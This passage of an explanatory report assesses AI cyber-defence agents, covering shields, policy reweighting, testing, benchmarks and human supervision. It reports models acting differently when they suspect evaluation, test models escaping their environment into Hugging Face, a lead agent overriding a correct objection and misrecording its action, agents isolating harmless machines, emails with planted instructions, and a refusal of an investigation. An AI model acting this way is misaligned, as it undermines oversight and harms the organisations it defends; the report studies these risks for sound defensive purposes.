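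5. **List the safe actions.** For each unmarked position where it is the defender's turn, record the actions that lead to another unmarked position. These lists are the shield.

In use, the shield looks up the current position and lets the agent choose only from the recorded actions. The defender can guarantee keeping the rule indefinitely against any attacker the model allows if and only if the starting position is unmarked, as it was here.

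A short attack shows why looking ahead matters. The attacker starts on the gateway and reaches the workstation through a forgotten remote-access link. The defender inspects the workstation and finds the intruder. The attacker moves on to the database, the defender isolates the database, and the attacker destroys the workstation. Three machines are still active: the compromised gateway, the web server and the backup.

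Isolating the gateway now would leave only two machines active and break the rule. Doing nothing is also unsafe, because the attacker can destroy the gateway on the next turn. The shield therefore blocks both choices and permits only moves that bring a machine back, such as repairing the workstation.

### Why the guarantee depends on the model

The proof applies to the model network, and a real network can differ from it. Hsain and Almuhammadi assume that the defender knows the state of every machine, but the company has only its detector's alarms, 91% of which are false, so its shield would often look up the wrong position. Researchers have extended shields to partly observed networks, but those versions need further assumptions about what the defender can infer.

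The model also assumes that every command works, which was not true even in Nyberg and colleagues' cyber range. Omitting a connection from the model would be just as serious. If the designers had left out the forgotten remote-access link, the shield would have treated the attacker's first move as impossible.

The number of safe positions and the defender's freedom to act also depend on the limits assumed for the attacker. When Hsain and Almuhammadi let the attacker destroy machines without limit, the number of safe positions fell from 23,730 to 20,526. The network was still defensible, but the shield left the defender an average of 46% of its actions, down from 72%. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court et al., 2025) handles uncertainty by limiting the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Its guarantee also requires designers to know the probabilities that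 govern safety.

The number of positions is another obstacle, because each extra machine multiplies it by five. A network of ten machines would have about 469 million. A company with hundreds of laptops would have to treat them as a few groups, and the model would not distinguish the one laptop that sends out the invoices. The resulting shield is also hard to review. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that people often find a shield's decisions as difficult to interpret as those of the learned system it restricts.

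Even a correct shield guarantees only the rule its designers wrote. Hsain and Almuhammadi tested five versions of the network or its rules, and the defender could keep the rule in all of them. They then trained attackers and defenders against each other, with the shield restricting both. When they removed the forgotten link, 80.7% of machines were clean on average. When they connected nearly all the machines to one another, only 22.7% were, even though the two networks had almost the same number of safe positions (23,858 and 23,310).

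Weakening the rule can make a network look easier to defend. Requiring only two active machines instead of three raised the number of safe positions to 33,966, because "safe" then meant a weaker guarantee. The company should therefore read the rule behind each vendor's proof before comparing the proofs.

### Reweighting a trained policy

Some priorities are hard to express as prohibitions. A company may want its agent to put more effort into protecting customer data this week without forbidding anything. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, offer a way to do this without retraining. They mix the trained policy with another policy that favours confidentiality, integrity or availability:

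$$P_{\text{mixed}}(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{trained}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{alignment}}(a)$$

Each $P(a)$ is the probability a policy gives action $a$, given what the agent observes at that step. The agent uses only the trained policy when $\alpha$ is 0 and only the alignment policy when $\alpha$ is 1. The alignment policy scores each action by how much it helps the chosen priority and gives higher-scoring actions a higher probability. In the adaptive version, $\alpha$ is 1 when the agent sees that an attacker has hit a server relevant to that priority, and 0 otherwise.

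They tested this on versions of the CAGE 2 network with 16, 31, 46 and 61 machines. Each had login, database and web servers that the standard reward did not cover. The alignment score is the share of steps in which the agent chose an action that served the priority. For comparison, they trained agents with a bonus for such actions, a form of reward shaping.

With a large bonus, reward shaping averaged about 0.91 across the three priorities on the smallest network, but scored between 0.00 and 0.21 on the largest. Full reweighting scored about 1.0 at every size, and adaptive switching scored about 0.52. The next table gives the results for confidentiality against an attacker that targets the critical servers. Damage is a weighted measure of harm to those servers, so lower is better. Episodes were longer on the larger network, so rewards can be compared only within a column.

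| Defender | Alignment, 16 machines | Reward | Damage | Alignment, 61 machines | Reward | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only monitors | 0.00 | −3,199 | 0.61 | 0.00 | −9,248 | 0.63 |
| Trained policy alone | 0.00 | −588 | 0.61 | 0.00 | −2,358 | 0.61 |
| Reward shaping | 0.90 | −723 | 0.27 | 0.06 | −4,028 | 0.35 |
| Equal mix ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 0.53 | −991 | 0.29 | 0.50 | −4,560 | 0.31 |
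| Full reweighting ($\alpha = 1$) | 1.00 | −3,648 | 0.27 | 1.00 | −16,992 | 0.31 |
| Adaptive switching | 0.52 | −970 | 0.28 | 0.52 | −4,332 | 0.32 |

Full reweighting protected the critical servers but neglected the rest of the network so badly that it earned a lower reward than an agent that only monitored. Adaptive switching limited damage to those servers almost as well with a much smaller loss of reward, which its alignment score of 0.52 doesn't reflect. It was hardly better than a constant equal mix, but its advantage was clearer against an attacker that ignored the critical servers. Against that attacker, the adaptive agent lost 731 points, almost the same as the trained policy alone (729), while the equal mix lost 804 and full reweighting lost 2,964.

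On the smallest network, reward shaping did better than adaptive switching on both reward and damage, so a company whose priorities seldom change might prefer to retrain. It would first need to check that the training still works on a network of its own size, because reward shaping for availability had no effect on the damage on a network of 61 machines.

None of these methods is a hard constraint. Mixing two policies makes some actions less likely without ruling any out. If the trained policy has a 20% chance of isolating the payment server and the alignment policy has a 1% chance, an equal mix has a 10.5% chance. Even full reweighting leaves every action with a nonzero probability, because the formula for the alignment policy never gives zero.

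Adaptive switching also begins only after an attacker has hit a critical server. The agent sees the damage one step later, and until then the trained policy acts without adjustment. That delay matters most for confidentiality, since nobody can take back stolen data. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest switching at early signs of an intrusion, which would shorten the delay but produce more false switches. They also distinguish their method from safe reinforcement learning, which enforces explicit constraints. The company could use both, with reweighting to set priorities and a gateway to block forbidden actions.

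### Where rules fail

Ligo and colleagues accept that no rule can prevent an outcome nobody foresaw, and they consider it impractical to write a rule for every situation. They suggest general principles that exclude whole classes of outcome. A rule such as "never interrupt sales" covers more than a list of servers does, but the gateway can enforce it only if it can identify which commands would interrupt sales, and someone still has to discover, for example, that sales depend on a particular database account.

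Rules can also conflict. Suppose the gateway must never allow the payment server to be isolated, but must always cut off a machine that is sending out customers' card details. If an intruder sends card details out from the payment server, both rules apply. The company has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority, or provide another response, such as blocking all of the server's traffic except its connection to the bank.

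Designers can find some conflicts before they deploy a shield. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a check that a safe action will be available in every possible state. If the check fails, the designers have to change the rules or give the agent more options. Many simpler systems do nothing when no action is permitted, which may be the most harmful choice during an attack.

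Attackers can also learn the exemptions. An intruder who discovers that the agent never isolates the payment server has good reason to hide there. Keeping the list of exempt machines secret offers limited protection, because an attacker can trigger alarms on several machines and see which stay connected. If the agent may isolate the payment server only while its backup is running, the attacker can disable the backup first. If isolations expire after an hour, an intruder on an isolated laptop can stay inactive until then. Exempt machines therefore need closer monitoring than the rest, fewer exploitable programs, and an analyst who can respond to their alarms at night.

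## Testing the agent before it is given authority

The gateway limits the damage a bad decision can do, but its limits don't show how often the agent makes one. An agent that may isolate only 20 laptops an hour can still choose the wrong 20. The company needs evidence of how well the agent chooses before giving it any authority, and can start with tests in which mistakes harm nobody.

### Five tests, from old logs to live traffic

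The table lists the tests in order, from the one that needs the fewest resources to the one closest to real use. Passing a test justifies moving on to the next one, but not skipping it.

| Test | Failures it can reveal | Failures it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past incidents | Missed attacks and actions aimed at the wrong machine | The consequences of the agent's actions |
| Simulation | Rare mistakes, over thousands of episodes | Anything caused by a detail the simulator leaves out |
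| Emulation on real software | Commands that fail or break something else | Disruption to real staff and customers |
| Exercise against human or AI attackers | Weaknesses that an opponent can find and exploit | Weaknesses that these opponents missed |
| Shadow mode | False alarms on the company's own traffic | The effects of the proposed actions, and most missed attacks |

In a replay, engineers feed the agent the logs of an old incident in their original order and compare its proposals with what investigators later established. They can repeat this after every update. But the logs don't change in response to the agent's actions. If the agent isolates a laptop at 10:02, the logs still show the intruder using it at 10:05, so the rest of the replay is less informative after the agent's first action.

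A simulator reacts to the agent's actions, but only in ways its designers modelled. Emulation can also expose faults in the tools the agent relies on, such as the delayed alerts and lost responses that Nyberg and colleagues encountered in their cyber range.

In an exercise, the opponents change tactics when one fails. In February 2025, Anthropic entered its model Claude in the qualifying round of an American student competition, where teams spent eight hours protecting vulnerable networks from live attackers. Claude came 10th out of 28, but its rank is hard to interpret because the attackers targeted it less aggressively than they did the human teams.

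Shadow mode means running the agent on live data, recording the actions it proposes and executing none of them. A flagged laptop stays connected, so analysts can watch what it does next and find out whether the alarm was right. The drawback is that the agent may keep proposing to isolate the same laptop, because its first proposal was never carried out.

*BlueSTAR* describes a dry run on a practice network under attack. Given raw security logs, the small language model GPT-4o mini proposed 469 actions, of which 18 were correct. It proposed isolating the defender's own machine 313 times and deleting an account that the network's certificate system depends on five times. A more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, made 20 proposals from raw logs, all wrong. When GPT-4o mini instead received short summaries of suspicious activity, it proposed four actions, all correct. The 313 isolation proposals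 probably aren't separate mistakes, since the machine stayed connected after each one, but in live use the first might have disabled the defender.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose an agent does something harmful in a fraction $p$ of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no harmful action in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

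$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So 300 trials with no harmful action support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 30,000 support a claim that it is below 1 in 10,000. One harmful action raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the company would need about 470 trials to support the 1% claim.

Realistic tests are too slow to support the stronger claims. Each episode in Nyberg and colleagues' cyber range took two hours, after half an hour for the restored network to settle. At that pace, 30,000 episodes would take more than eight years on one range. Nyberg and colleagues ran about 30 episodes for each agent, so even if an agent had never failed, the tests would have supported only the claim that its failure rate was below about 10%.

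For the payment server, suppose the company will accept at most one wrong isolation a year. If each day in shadow mode counts as a trial, the failure rate has to be below 1 in 365, and showing that takes 1,095 clean days, or three years. Counting each check as a trial doesn't shorten the test. At 1,000 checks a day, the failure rate per check has to be below 1 in 365,000, and collecting enough clean checks still takes three years.

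Repeating a test adds no evidence unless something varies between runs. If an agent always responds to the same logs in the same way, replaying 10 incidents 30 times each amounts to 10 trials, not 300. Ten trials without a failure would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 26%.

The bound also assumes that conditions occur as often in testing as they will in use, but an attacker can change how often they occur. Suppose the agent wrongly isolates the payment server only when a burst of failed logins coincides with the nightly backup, which happens in one trial in 100,000. The agent has about a 74% chance of passing 30,000 random trials. An attacker who discovers the weakness can produce failed logins during every backup, and the agent will then fail every time. Random trials can't put a useful limit on that risk, so testers have to search for such combinations deliberately.

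Changes to the network cause a similar problem. If the company moves its payments to a new supplier, the old trials no longer reflect the server's normal traffic. Retraining is a bigger problem, because it produces a policy that hasn't been through any of the trials.

### QinetiQ's evaluation for UK defence

The British defence company QinetiQ has tried out a formal process for testing these agents, based on a blueprint from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The process has six phases and includes repeated cycles of testing and improvement, guided by a list of risks that the evaluators estimate, report and update.

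In a project under ARCD, the British research programme, QinetiQ independently evaluated agents trained by three other companies, Applied Data Science Partners, BMT and Frazer-Nash. The test network imitated a military communications network, with two types of attacker and a range of users. QinetiQ scored the agents on four mission objectives, which reflected what each type of user needed the network to do. These scores are closer to what an organisation cares about than a count of compromised machines.

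The researchers measured performance with no attack and no defence, then under attack, and then with the agent trying to restore the network. They also ran the agent with no attack to see whether it interfered with users, and tested it in different scenarios.

The quiet runs matter because a test that included only attacks would miss any harm the agent does the rest of the time. Suppose the company's staff complete 60% of their tasks during an attack without the agent and 85% with it, but on a day with no attack they complete 98% without the agent and 93% with it. The agent gains 25 percentage points during attacks and loses 5 at all other times, so judged on completed tasks alone, it would be worth running only if the network were under attack more than a sixth of the time.

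The evaluators also developed tools for interpreting the agents' behaviour, though QinetiQ's published account doesn't describe how the tools work. Such tools have limits. When Nyberg and colleagues trained a human-readable decision tree to imitate one of their agents, the tree didn't fully represent the agent's policy.

When the evaluators moved the best agent from PrimAITE to the more realistic PalisAIDE, they found the differences in configuration and signs that more varied training would make agents more robust. The project has no published scores, so it is evidence that the process can find problems, but not that the agent is safe. QinetiQ leaves standards for accepting an agent to future work, so the process still has no agreed pass mark.

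### Replaying an attack against each new defence

In *COHORT*, Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026) used emulation to test defensive changes proposed by LLM agents. The emulated networks ran the actual software of commercial firewalls and routers. An automated tool carried out a scripted attack, such as encrypting files for ransom. One agent then proposed a change, a second wrote the commands and a third reviewed them. The tool repeated the attack, and two checks tested whether the attacked machine could still reach the local network and the internet.

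A change counted as a success if fewer of the attack's steps worked and both checks passed. The study covered 1,782 attempted changes across four attacks on three networks. Every agent used GPT-5.4 mini, a small model.

| Design | Successful changes | Changes that kept both connections working |
|---|---|---|
| One agent doing everything | 10.7% | 92.0% |
| Separate agents, no revision after review | 38.6% | 94.3% |
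| Separate agents, with revision after review | 46.7% | 88.0% |

Allowing revisions produced more successful changes, but it also raised the share that broke a connection from 5.7% to 12.0%. On a live network, each such break would have cut a machine off from something it needed.

Repeating the attack exposed errors that review had missed. Changes that restricted what programs and users could do on a machine worked 63.3% of the time, but filtering rules on network devices worked only 5.8%. Many of these rules were written correctly but placed on the wrong device or after a rule that had already let the traffic through. The reviewing agent missed these errors because it checked the commands without seeing where the traffic went.

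The definition of success is generous, because a change only has to stop one step of an attack. Even when the system combined its successful changes, the share of attack steps that worked fell by only about 52 percentage points before levelling off. The connection checks are also narrow. Some changes stopped users from running common programs such as curl, which fetches data from websites. If the company's invoicing script uses curl, both checks could pass while invoices stop going out. Frydman and colleagues tested only Linux machines and attackers that follow a script, and they intend engineers to review the changes before using them.

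### Language models as investigators

Most benchmarks for LLM defenders test whether they can work out what happened, and recent models do this well on familiar material. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used 31 questions from a public training exercise about a defaced website and a ransomware infection. With access to the logs, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, GPT-5.6 Sol 91.4% and Claude Fable 5 88.4%.

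The exercise dates from 2017, so its answers may be in the models' training data. To check, Kassianik and colleagues asked the questions without giving the models any tools. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 50.5% and Opus 4.8 scored 50.0%, while Fable 5 scored 14.6%. Fable 5's slightly lower score with tools may therefore be the best evidence of investigative skill. For 23 of the 31 questions, the researchers also gave the models earlier findings that a defender facing a new incident would have to discover.

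Scores are much lower when agents have to build a case from scratch. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 370 cases based on 56 reconstructed attacks, and varied which logs were available. On average, the agents retrieved enough evidence to establish 44.3% of the attack actions that the logs could have revealed, but their reports cited enough evidence for only 25.0%. A company that keeps fewer logs than the benchmark's designers did should therefore test the agent on its own logs.

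*SIR-Bench* (2026) measures how well an agent judges whether an alarm is real, which is the judgement that matters most for the company. The agent recognised 97.1% of real attacks and rejected 73.4% of false alarms, about as many as human analysts do. If it did equally well on the company's alarms, it would pass on 9.6 of the 9.9 real ones each day and 27 of the 100 false ones. Of the alarms it passed on, 27% would be real, compared with 9% of alarms now, and isolating the payment server would become worthwhile.

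That conclusion depends on how typical the company's false alarms are. If the agent rejected only half of them, isolating the server would lose money again. The benchmark's 794 cases also come from only 129 patterns of past incident. If cases with the same pattern tend to succeed or fail together, a perfect score would support an upper limit of only about 2.3% on the failure rate, compared with 0.4% if all 794 cases were independent.

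### Language models as responders

Finding an intrusion doesn't guarantee a good response. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models copies of the disks from ten hacked servers, along with the alerts from a security product. Most of the attackers' actions had raised no alert. Each model reported what it found and wrote a plan for repairing the server. Three language models graded the reports and plans against 280 checkpoints, but nobody carried out the plans.

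| Model | Detection score | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7% | 61.2% |

All 23 models did worse at planning than at detection. A typical plan began correctly, for example by stopping a malicious program, but then omitted steps such as replacing stolen passwords or checking that the business's services still worked.

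Opus 4.7's lead depends on how one counts refusals. The model refused to investigate one of the ten servers on safety grounds, and its scores are averages over the other nine. Counting the refusal as zero lowers those scores to 71.1% and 59.2%. An agent that refuses to investigate is no help during a real attack, so the company should count refusals as failures. Opus 4.7 was also one of the three graders and may have favoured its own answers.

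Agents that can execute a response may choose the wrong target even when another agent has identified the right one. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes an exercise in which the lead agent isolated the wrong one of two remote-access servers. A second agent identified the compromised server and objected, but the lead refused to change the target. The second agent's final record named the wrong server as the one isolated, although its written account identified the right one.

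*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) measured how often such errors happen. Four models each faced 40 simulated incidents in which an attacker stole a password through a fraudulent email, spread to other machines and tried to take data. Each model had 15 steps to search logs and read emails, some of which contained planted instructions. It could also isolate machines, block web domains or reset accounts. In the table, a wrong action is any of these three responses aimed at something that was not part of the attack. The fourth column is calculated from the second and third.

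| Model | Incidents in which it acted | Incidents with a wrong action | Wrong action, when it acted | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65.0% | 70% | 3.45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 3.07 |
| Gemini 3 | 75.0% | 57.5% | 77% | 2.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45.0% | 72% | 2.37 |

All four models correctly identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they often acted on harmless targets too. They took roughly half of their actions without first looking at trustworthy evidence about the target.

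Barnes considers Sonnet 4.5 partly calibrated because it waited longest and had the fewest incidents with a wrong action. But it also acted least often, and when it did act, it was wrong about as often as DeepSeek 3.2. Its better record therefore seems to come from acting less rather than from choosing targets more accurately.

These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may show more restraint. Their high investigation scores don't show that they do, because the models Barnes tested could also identify the real threat. The company should ask for a newer model's rate of wrong actions, including in incidents where there is no attack.

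### Results that mislead

Average reward was misleading in Barnes's test. Sonnet 4.5 took wrong actions in the fewest incidents but had the lowest average reward. The reward capped the penalties for wrong actions and did not penalize letting an attack continue, so a model could score well by trying many responses.

*BlueSTAR* has a score that tries to include the defender's own harm:

$$R = P \times M \times (1 - 0.2D)$$

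Here $P$ falls as the attacker gains access, $M$ falls as the attacker damages important systems, and $D$ rises from 0 to 1 as the defender isolates or restarts machines that the attacker isn't using. The final term can't fall below 0.8, so a defender that isolated every healthy machine would lose at most a fifth of its score. Isolating a machine that the attacker *is* using doesn't lower the score through $D$, even if the whole company depends on that machine. In one test, the LLM isolated the server that checks staff logins, and its stated reason was that stopping password theft was worth the disruption. That may have been the right decision, but the score couldn't reflect the disruption it caused.

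An average can also hide large differences between episodes. Nyberg and colleagues' more cautious agent had an average cost of 8,597 against the exploring attacker with simulated staff present, with a standard deviation of 4,745. A vendor should therefore report the worst episodes, as Bates and colleagues did, and count wrong isolations separately.

A result from a single training run may be due to luck, as the large differences between runs of Zaro's neural network showed. A company that buys one trained agent can test that agent, but the result doesn't apply to the version the vendor trains next month. If the vendor trained 25 agents and chose the one with the highest score, that agent needs a new test, because some of its lead probably came from chance.

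Defenders score better against familiar attackers. In Nyberg and colleagues' test, the attacker's strategy affected the scores more than the presence of staff did, and removing a few machines from the network had no significant effect. In *COHORT*, the agent that proposed each change had read a report of the same attack that was later used to test the change. Frydman and colleagues needed to repeat the attack to measure each change's effect, but a real intruder could switch to another method. The company should hide some attacks from the developers and let the testers change their methods once they have seen how the agent responds.

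An agent may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute describes a recent model that usually considered whether it was being evaluated. A defender that recognises a practice network might act more carefully there than on a real one. The test would then understate the risk.

While developing *OpenSec*, Barnes found that models were less likely to isolate machines or block domains when the evidence lacked realistic details about its origin. The models may have detected that the scenario was artificial, or they may have treated the evidence as less reliable. Either way, a less realistic test would have made them look more restrained than they were.

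Shadow mode gives an agent fewer clues that it is being tested, because the users and traffic are real. But an agent that checks its work can notice that the laptops it tried to isolate are still online. Testers can hide this for a while by having the tools report success, but the laptops' continuing traffic may reveal it. A more useful check is to insert unmarked staged attacks into the live data and compare the agent's proposals with those it made for the same attacks on the practice network. If the agent proposes many more isolations on live data, the company shouldn't rely on the practice results.

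## Granting, supervising and withdrawing authority to respond

Tests show how good an agent's proposals are, but the company still has to decide which ones the agent may carry out without asking. The company can decide separately for each action and time of day, and can reverse a decision later. It also has to decide what people should do while the agent works.

### Four roles for a person

| Person's role | If nobody responds | Where it suits | Main weakness |
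|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | The agent does nothing | Rare, slow or very harmful actions | Delay and habitual approval |
| Can veto an action within a time limit | The agent acts | Frequent actions that can wait a few minutes | Nobody may be watching |
| Reviews actions afterwards | The action stands until the review | Reversible actions | The harm has already happened |
| Sets goals and limits in advance | The agent acts within the limits | Actions too fast for a person to follow | Situations that nobody foresaw |

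Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that the NCSC distinguishes people "in the loop", who approve actions beforehand, from people "on the loop", who monitor the agent and can step in. Approval and veto work almost identically when an analyst is at the desk. But if the analyst is asleep, an agent that needs approval does nothing, while one that only waits for a veto always acts. The company therefore also has to specify what happens when nobody is available to supervise the agent.

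The company can estimate the cost of a veto period. Suppose the agent gives an analyst five minutes to veto the isolation of a laptop in office hours. If an intruder does £5,000 of damage in twenty minutes at a steady rate, the wait costs £1,250 when the alarm is right, or about £112 per alarm averaged over all alarms. Wrong isolations cost £455 per alarm on the same basis, so the wait saves money if the analyst vetoes more than a quarter of the wrong isolations and none of the right ones. But if all 110 alarms a day had a five-minute veto period, someone would have to spend more than nine hours a day watching them.

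### Kott's argument against intervening

Kott argues that a human supervisor, the usual safeguard for a risky machine, is unlikely to help by stepping in when the agent goes wrong, and compares the agent to a self-driving car. When a pedestrian suddenly appears in the road, the passenger can grab the controls and swerve, or let the car's collision-avoidance system act. The right choice depends on which is more likely to avoid the pedestrian. The passenger has driven less since buying the car, and so is probably out of practice and less alert.

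Kott considers a person even less likely to intervene successfully in cyber defence than in a self-driving car. Engineers designed cars for human drivers, whereas events on a network are too numerous and too brief for people to follow. A supervisor should therefore not interrupt a fast response, but later change the agent's goals and constraints or give it new examples to learn from.

This argument is strongest when the action is fast and the agent is right more often than the person. The company can't assume its agent is right more often, because 91% of its alarms are false. An analyst may also know something the agent doesn't, for example that the IT department is moving files to a new server that evening. Kott has in mind a vehicle or robot whose communications malware has disabled, but an agent on an office network can usually reach somebody.

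Many defensive actions also leave time for a decision. Wiping and restoring the payment server takes hours, so spending ten minutes checking first adds little delay and could save recent records. Isolating a laptop takes seconds, but nobody needs to interrupt it, because reconnecting the laptop later undoes most of the harm. The decision is harder when an action is both urgent and harmful, such as isolating the payment server while an intruder may be copying card details from it. The agent could immediately block all of the server's connections except the one to the bank, and call a person to decide whether to block that one too.

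Kott's point about lost practice also applies to approving responses. The JAPCC, a military research centre that works with NATO, warns that operators become complacent after long stable periods with few critical decisions. An analyst might have to approve isolating the payment server for real only once in several years. The company can rehearse that decision, including cases where the analyst should refuse.

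### How analysts use an agent's verdicts

The value of having people check an agent's decisions depends on how often they catch its mistakes. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested this with Microsoft's agent for sorting suspicious emails. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. A group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and short explanations, and a control group of 52 worked without them. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono gave each analyst in the first group two false verdicts with plausible explanations, one clearing a malicious email and the other labelling a harmless one malicious.

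The table shows how often the analysts' answers matched the agent's verdict.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Analysts who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, and right | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, but wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, and right | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, but wrong | 46% | 17% |

Analysts deferred to the agent when it called an email harmless. This helped them when the agent was right, but made them nearly three times as likely to miss an attack when the agent was wrong. They also overruled 12% of the agent's correct "malicious" verdicts and 14% of its correct "harmless" ones.

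Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts, because neither difference in the first two rows is statistically significant. However, each analyst saw only one wrong "malicious" verdict. The 95% interval for the 6-point difference runs from about −13 to +25 points, so the trial could have missed a sizeable effect.

The trial's wrong "malicious" verdicts are the closest equivalent to the company's false alarms. If the company's analysts judged proposed isolations as well as the group that saw the verdicts judged emails, they would approve about 9 of the 10 right isolations each day and 54 of the 100 wrong ones. About 14% of the approved isolations would be right, up from 9% but still below the 17% needed for the payment server. Analysts working without the agent's verdict would do about equally well, so deference isn't the only problem. However, the analysts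 in the trial spent less than a minute on each email, and a decision about the server should take much longer.

Bono recommends letting the agent close the emails it considers harmless, without showing them to analysts. Doing so accounted for most of the gain in productivity, with analysts finding 3.1 to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, depending on the agent's accuracy and the share of emails that were malicious. But analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict still caught the attack 54% of the time, and closing those emails automatically would remove their chance to catch it.

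Improving the agent's own checks can also reduce missed attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a language model commits to a conclusion about an alert and a separate review then tests it. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to keep it open. It reduced the share of missed attacks from 40.4% to 3.1%, but its designers still recommend human review of high-impact decisions.

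### Explanations and autonomy modes

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four ways of explaining an AI system's recommendation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each type of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Trust score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A confidence bar | 65% | 54.2 |
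| A short written reason | 71% | 62.7 |
| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 71.4 |
| A confidence bar with an optional written reason | 82% | 77.9 |

The style of explanation affected decisions as well as confidence, and novices tended to accept fluent written explanations uncritically. But nobody judged alerts without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of these styles is better than none. Bono's trial has the same limitation, because the analysts who saw verdicts always saw explanations too. Rajhans calls the last column "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about trust. Measuring calibration would also require comparing people's trust with how often the system was right.

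The British programme ARCD also studied explanations, mainly as a way to make users more confident and willing to accept autonomous decisions. Revell (2023), in *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?*, warns evaluators not to confuse the quality of an explanation with the quality of the agent's performance. One ARCD project, for example, built a clear interface through which users could question a model about its decisions, but the model was poor at recognising malicious insiders.

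ARCD later looked at how people might supervise agents. Frazer-Nash describes a control console, built by the company Tulpa, that lets users manage agents at different levels of autonomy, including by setting policies and monitoring performance. Another ARCD agent, VIRA, can either contain an attack itself or recommend the action to an operator with no security training. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) reports that military users evaluated prototypes with several autonomy modes, to explore whether the modes could build trust and encourage adoption. The report gives no results, and greater trust or adoption would not in itself show that decisions had improved. The successor project, which Frazer-Nash announced in July 2025, concentrates on giving human users a clearer picture of what is happening on a network.

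*Adapt and Overcome* surveyed 103 people about ten imagined situations in which an AI teammate helped with incident response, and interviewed 22 of them. The results support giving the AI more autonomy when the team's work is predictable and follows formal procedures. This is a sensible starting point for deciding when to allow more autonomy, but the survey measured opinions of such a teammate and did not test how well people worked with one.

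### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

In May 2026, cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) published joint guidance on AI agents, mainly those built on language models. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organisations to use these agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. An agent should not carry out a high-impact action without a person approving it first. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent left to decide could misjudge an action and proceed without it.

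The agencies list system resets and the deletion of critical records among the actions where errors do serious harm, so wiping the payment server would need approval. They suggest that moderate-stakes actions should require agreement among several agents, and that high-stakes actions should also require a person's approval. Agreement among agents provides little protection if they all rely on the same misleading logs.

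The guidance recommends sorting actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, much as the NCSC's framework does. Organisations should increase an agent's independence gradually and take it back after failures. Until testing methods and standards mature, the agencies put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that autonomy should increase only as assurance improves. It also said that agentic AI could greatly strengthen cyber defence.

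Kott and the agencies would agree about isolating a laptop in many cases, because limits set in advance can cover fast actions that do little harm. They disagree about actions that are both urgent and high-impact. LASR, a British research laboratory for AI security, calls human approval vital but doubts that people can respond fast enough as AI systems become more capable. The Five Eyes guidance includes no measurements of how well approval works, and Bono's results suggest that hurried approval adds little.

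In *Trust in AI*, a study of military command, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue that insisting on "meaningful human control" is no longer enough. They want armed forces to change their training and decision-making structures, not simply add oversight. For the company, that would mean giving whoever approves isolating a server enough time, independent evidence and the authority to refuse.

### Authority in four stages

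Security teams already introduce less powerful tools gradually. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), two researchers working inside a live security operations centre built an AI assistant that gathered evidence about alerts and drafted reports. They used it only for their own work until they felt comfortable relying on it to close cases. For the last four months of the study, they offered it as an option to experienced analysts, who still made the final decisions. Comfort is a weak test for moving to the next stage, and an agent that acts on its own needs to meet a measured standard first.

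The company should apply the stages below to each action separately. An agent could isolate laptops on its own while still only recommending what to do about the payment server.

| Stage | Evidence needed to begin | Accountable person | Trigger for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Good results in replays, simulation and exercises | Head of security operations | Any command reaches a live system |
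| Recommendation | 30 days of shadow mode, with a random sample of alarms investigated | Head of security operations | Analysts approve planted wrong recommendations about as often as right ones |
| Reversible action, such as isolating a laptop | Enough right alarms to exceed the break-even point, and successful tests of the limits and of reconnection | Head of IT | Too few right alarms, a failed reconnection or an isolated machine that was not on the permitted list |
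| Wider action, such as blocking a web address for everyone | Evidence from that action's own alarms, and a list of the services it could interrupt | Director in charge of the affected services | One serious mistake, or a change to those services |

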